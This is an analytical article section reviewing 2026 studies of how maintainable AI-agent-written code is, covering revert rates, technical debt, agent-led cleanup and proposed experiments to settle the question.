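Developers might have to change agents' code more often if it were unusually hard to maintain. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects, following each file for at least six months. Developers changed the agents' files about half as often in the first month, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole study, they made 1,543 changes to the agents' files and 1,695 to the people's, a difference of 9%. The difference in bug fixes was larger, with 181 in the agents' files and 284 in the people's.

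These results are better than critics of agents would expect, but Sawada and colleagues point out less flattering explanations: developers may avoid code they don't understand, and some of the files may not be in use. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files, so at that time it still mattered whether people could read the code.

The same paper cites less encouraging results from an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up at first, but in the longer term warnings from automatic checkers rose by 30% and the code became 41% more complex. Liu and colleagues, who also cite that study, report that it covered 807 projects and that the gain in speed was temporary. Both findings could be true, because each file can need little attention while the project as a whole becomes harder to work on.

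*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people and followed the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |

Codex did clearly better than people and Devin clearly worse, while the other three agents did not differ clearly from people. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote the code matters more than whether an agent wrote it. But developers choose which agent to use and what to give it, so Codex may have had easier tasks. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the projects that supplied the human ones. The study also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull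 request changed most, so it may have counted reverts of other changes to frequently edited files.

Kraishan also counts later commits to that file for every 100 lines that the pull request changed. The median was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also nearly ten times as long. At those rates, a typical human pull request of 52 lines would be followed by about 2.8 commits, and a typical Claude Code one of 495 lines by about 2.5. An agent that took twice as many lines to write the same feature would halve its figure if the number of later commits stayed the same, so this measure can make bloated code look easier to maintain.

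### Which models and software the studies cover

The studies by Kraishan, by Sawada and colleagues, and by Huang and colleagues all used the AIDev dataset, so the pull requests they examined date from July 2025 or earlier. The agents that wrote them were much weaker than those that built compilers and ported Bun in 2026. Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026 but combine all versions of each tool, so they can't be used to tell whether newer models leave less technical debt. None of the four studies covers Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

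None of these studies separates foundational software from application code either. Liu and colleagues and Kraishan checked code quality only in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which leaves out most compilers, kernels and browser engines. The figures on repetition do come from foundational software, since crewAI is a library, but they cover only that project and include no business app for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether agents write more repetitive code in a compiler than in a dashboard.

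### Can agents clean up their own code?

Agents can also clean up code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines in five months, without writing any of it by hand. Codex copied the patterns it found in the project, including bad ones, which then spread. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but couldn't keep up.

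They then wrote their preferences as rules that a program can check, such as using the project's shared functions instead of writing new ones. Codex now regularly looks for code that breaks the rules and submits small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The team also divided the product into layers and let each depend only on certain others. Automatic checks enforce this, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

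This is a practical answer to much of the complaint about clones. However, OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo gives no before-and-after measurements of the code. He also says nobody knows yet whether a program written entirely by agents will keep a coherent design over several years.

Software Improvement Group doubts that agents can fix a program once its code has become tangled. It argued in February 2026 that models struggled with large, old codebases, especially ones with few tests. Later that year, agents ported Bun from 535,496 lines of Zig to about 780,000 lines of Rust, so size alone no longer rules out using agents on a codebase, though Bun had an excellent test suite. Sawada and colleagues cite research in which agents asked to improve a program's structure mostly made superficial changes, while people made more varied improvements.

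When agents clean up code, they can check the result against the old program, as they can in a rewrite. An agent that merges duplicate code in a compiler can compare the new version with the old one on thousands of programs. The shop's two tax functions are harder to merge safely. Perhaps the one for refunds uses the rate on the day of purchase, and the other uses today's rate. They give the same answer until the rate changes, so an agent could merge them, pass every test, and introduce a bug. Someone who knows the tax rules has to decide whether the functions should differ. Clean-up may therefore be safer in well-tested foundational software than in a business app, even though a mistake in foundational software would affect more people.

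The firm also considers throwing the code away and generating a new version every week. It objects that FastRender may have cost millions of dollars to produce, and that every new version would need fresh security and reliability checks. Agents' work has since become far cheaper, as jcc showed, but each version would still need those checks. A new version of a library could also change undocumented quirks that its users rely on.

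### Does length matter if agents do the reading?

Some advocates argue that short, readable code matters less if no person will read it. Agents read quickly and don't get bored. Lopopolo's team accepts code that doesn't suit human taste as long as later agents can follow it. Cursor said that new agents could still understand FastRender's code and make progress despite its size.

Long code is harder for agents to work on too. Suppose a line takes ten tokens, the fragments of text that models read, and an agent can hold a million tokens at once. The 20,000-line browser would take up 200,000 tokens, so the agent could read all of it before changing anything. FastRender's 1.6 million lines of Rust would take up 16 million, so the agent could hold at most a sixteenth of the code at a time. It would have to rely on searches, which is how agents come to write duplicates. Models that can hold more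 tokens would ease the problem only until the code exceeded the new limit.

Good structure can matter more than length. An agent fixing a bug in a well-divided program might need to read only 2,000 lines, whether the whole program has 20,000 or two million. FastRender's tangled components are therefore probably a more serious problem than its line count, and Lopopolo's team enforces its layers strictly for the same reason.

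Extra code in foundational software also makes work for people outside the project. A company that depends on a library may have to compile it, ship it to customers and check it for security flaws, and every unnecessary function adds to that work. The users of a dashboard never see its code, so bloat there mostly makes work for the company that owns it.

### Evidence that would decide the question

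In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger comparison. They will take old bug reports and feature requests from mature open-source projects, restore the code to its state before developers dealt with them, and have agents do the work instead. They will then compare the technical debt in the developers' and agents' versions and how it grows from one release to the next. The agents will use the models GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5.

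This would provide the matched human comparison that Liu and colleagues lacked. But the researchers will use only changes from before 2021, to be sure that people wrote them, and the models may have seen those changes in training. They also plan to check the syntax with a Java parser, which would exclude the C code in projects like the Linux kernel. A bigger limitation is that each agent will start from code people wrote, so it won't have to build on its own earlier shortcuts.

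To measure how hard agents' code is to maintain, researchers could give agents a library and a business app and have them make 1,000 changes to each, one after another. Teams of people would do part of the same work on separate copies. The changes should be independent and come in random order, so that later ones aren't inherently harder. If an average change cost an agent $5 at the start and still cost about $5 at the end, with no more broken tests, the growing code wouldn't be a burden to agents. If it cost $20 at the end, the agents' earlier code would be making their later changes more expensive. People who had never seen the code could also make the last few changes, to test whether a team could still take over from the agents.

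Researchers could run a quicker test on FastRender. They could ask a late-2026 model to halve the length of the code, check that the shorter version draws the same set of pages as well as before, and then time other agents as they add ten new features to both versions.
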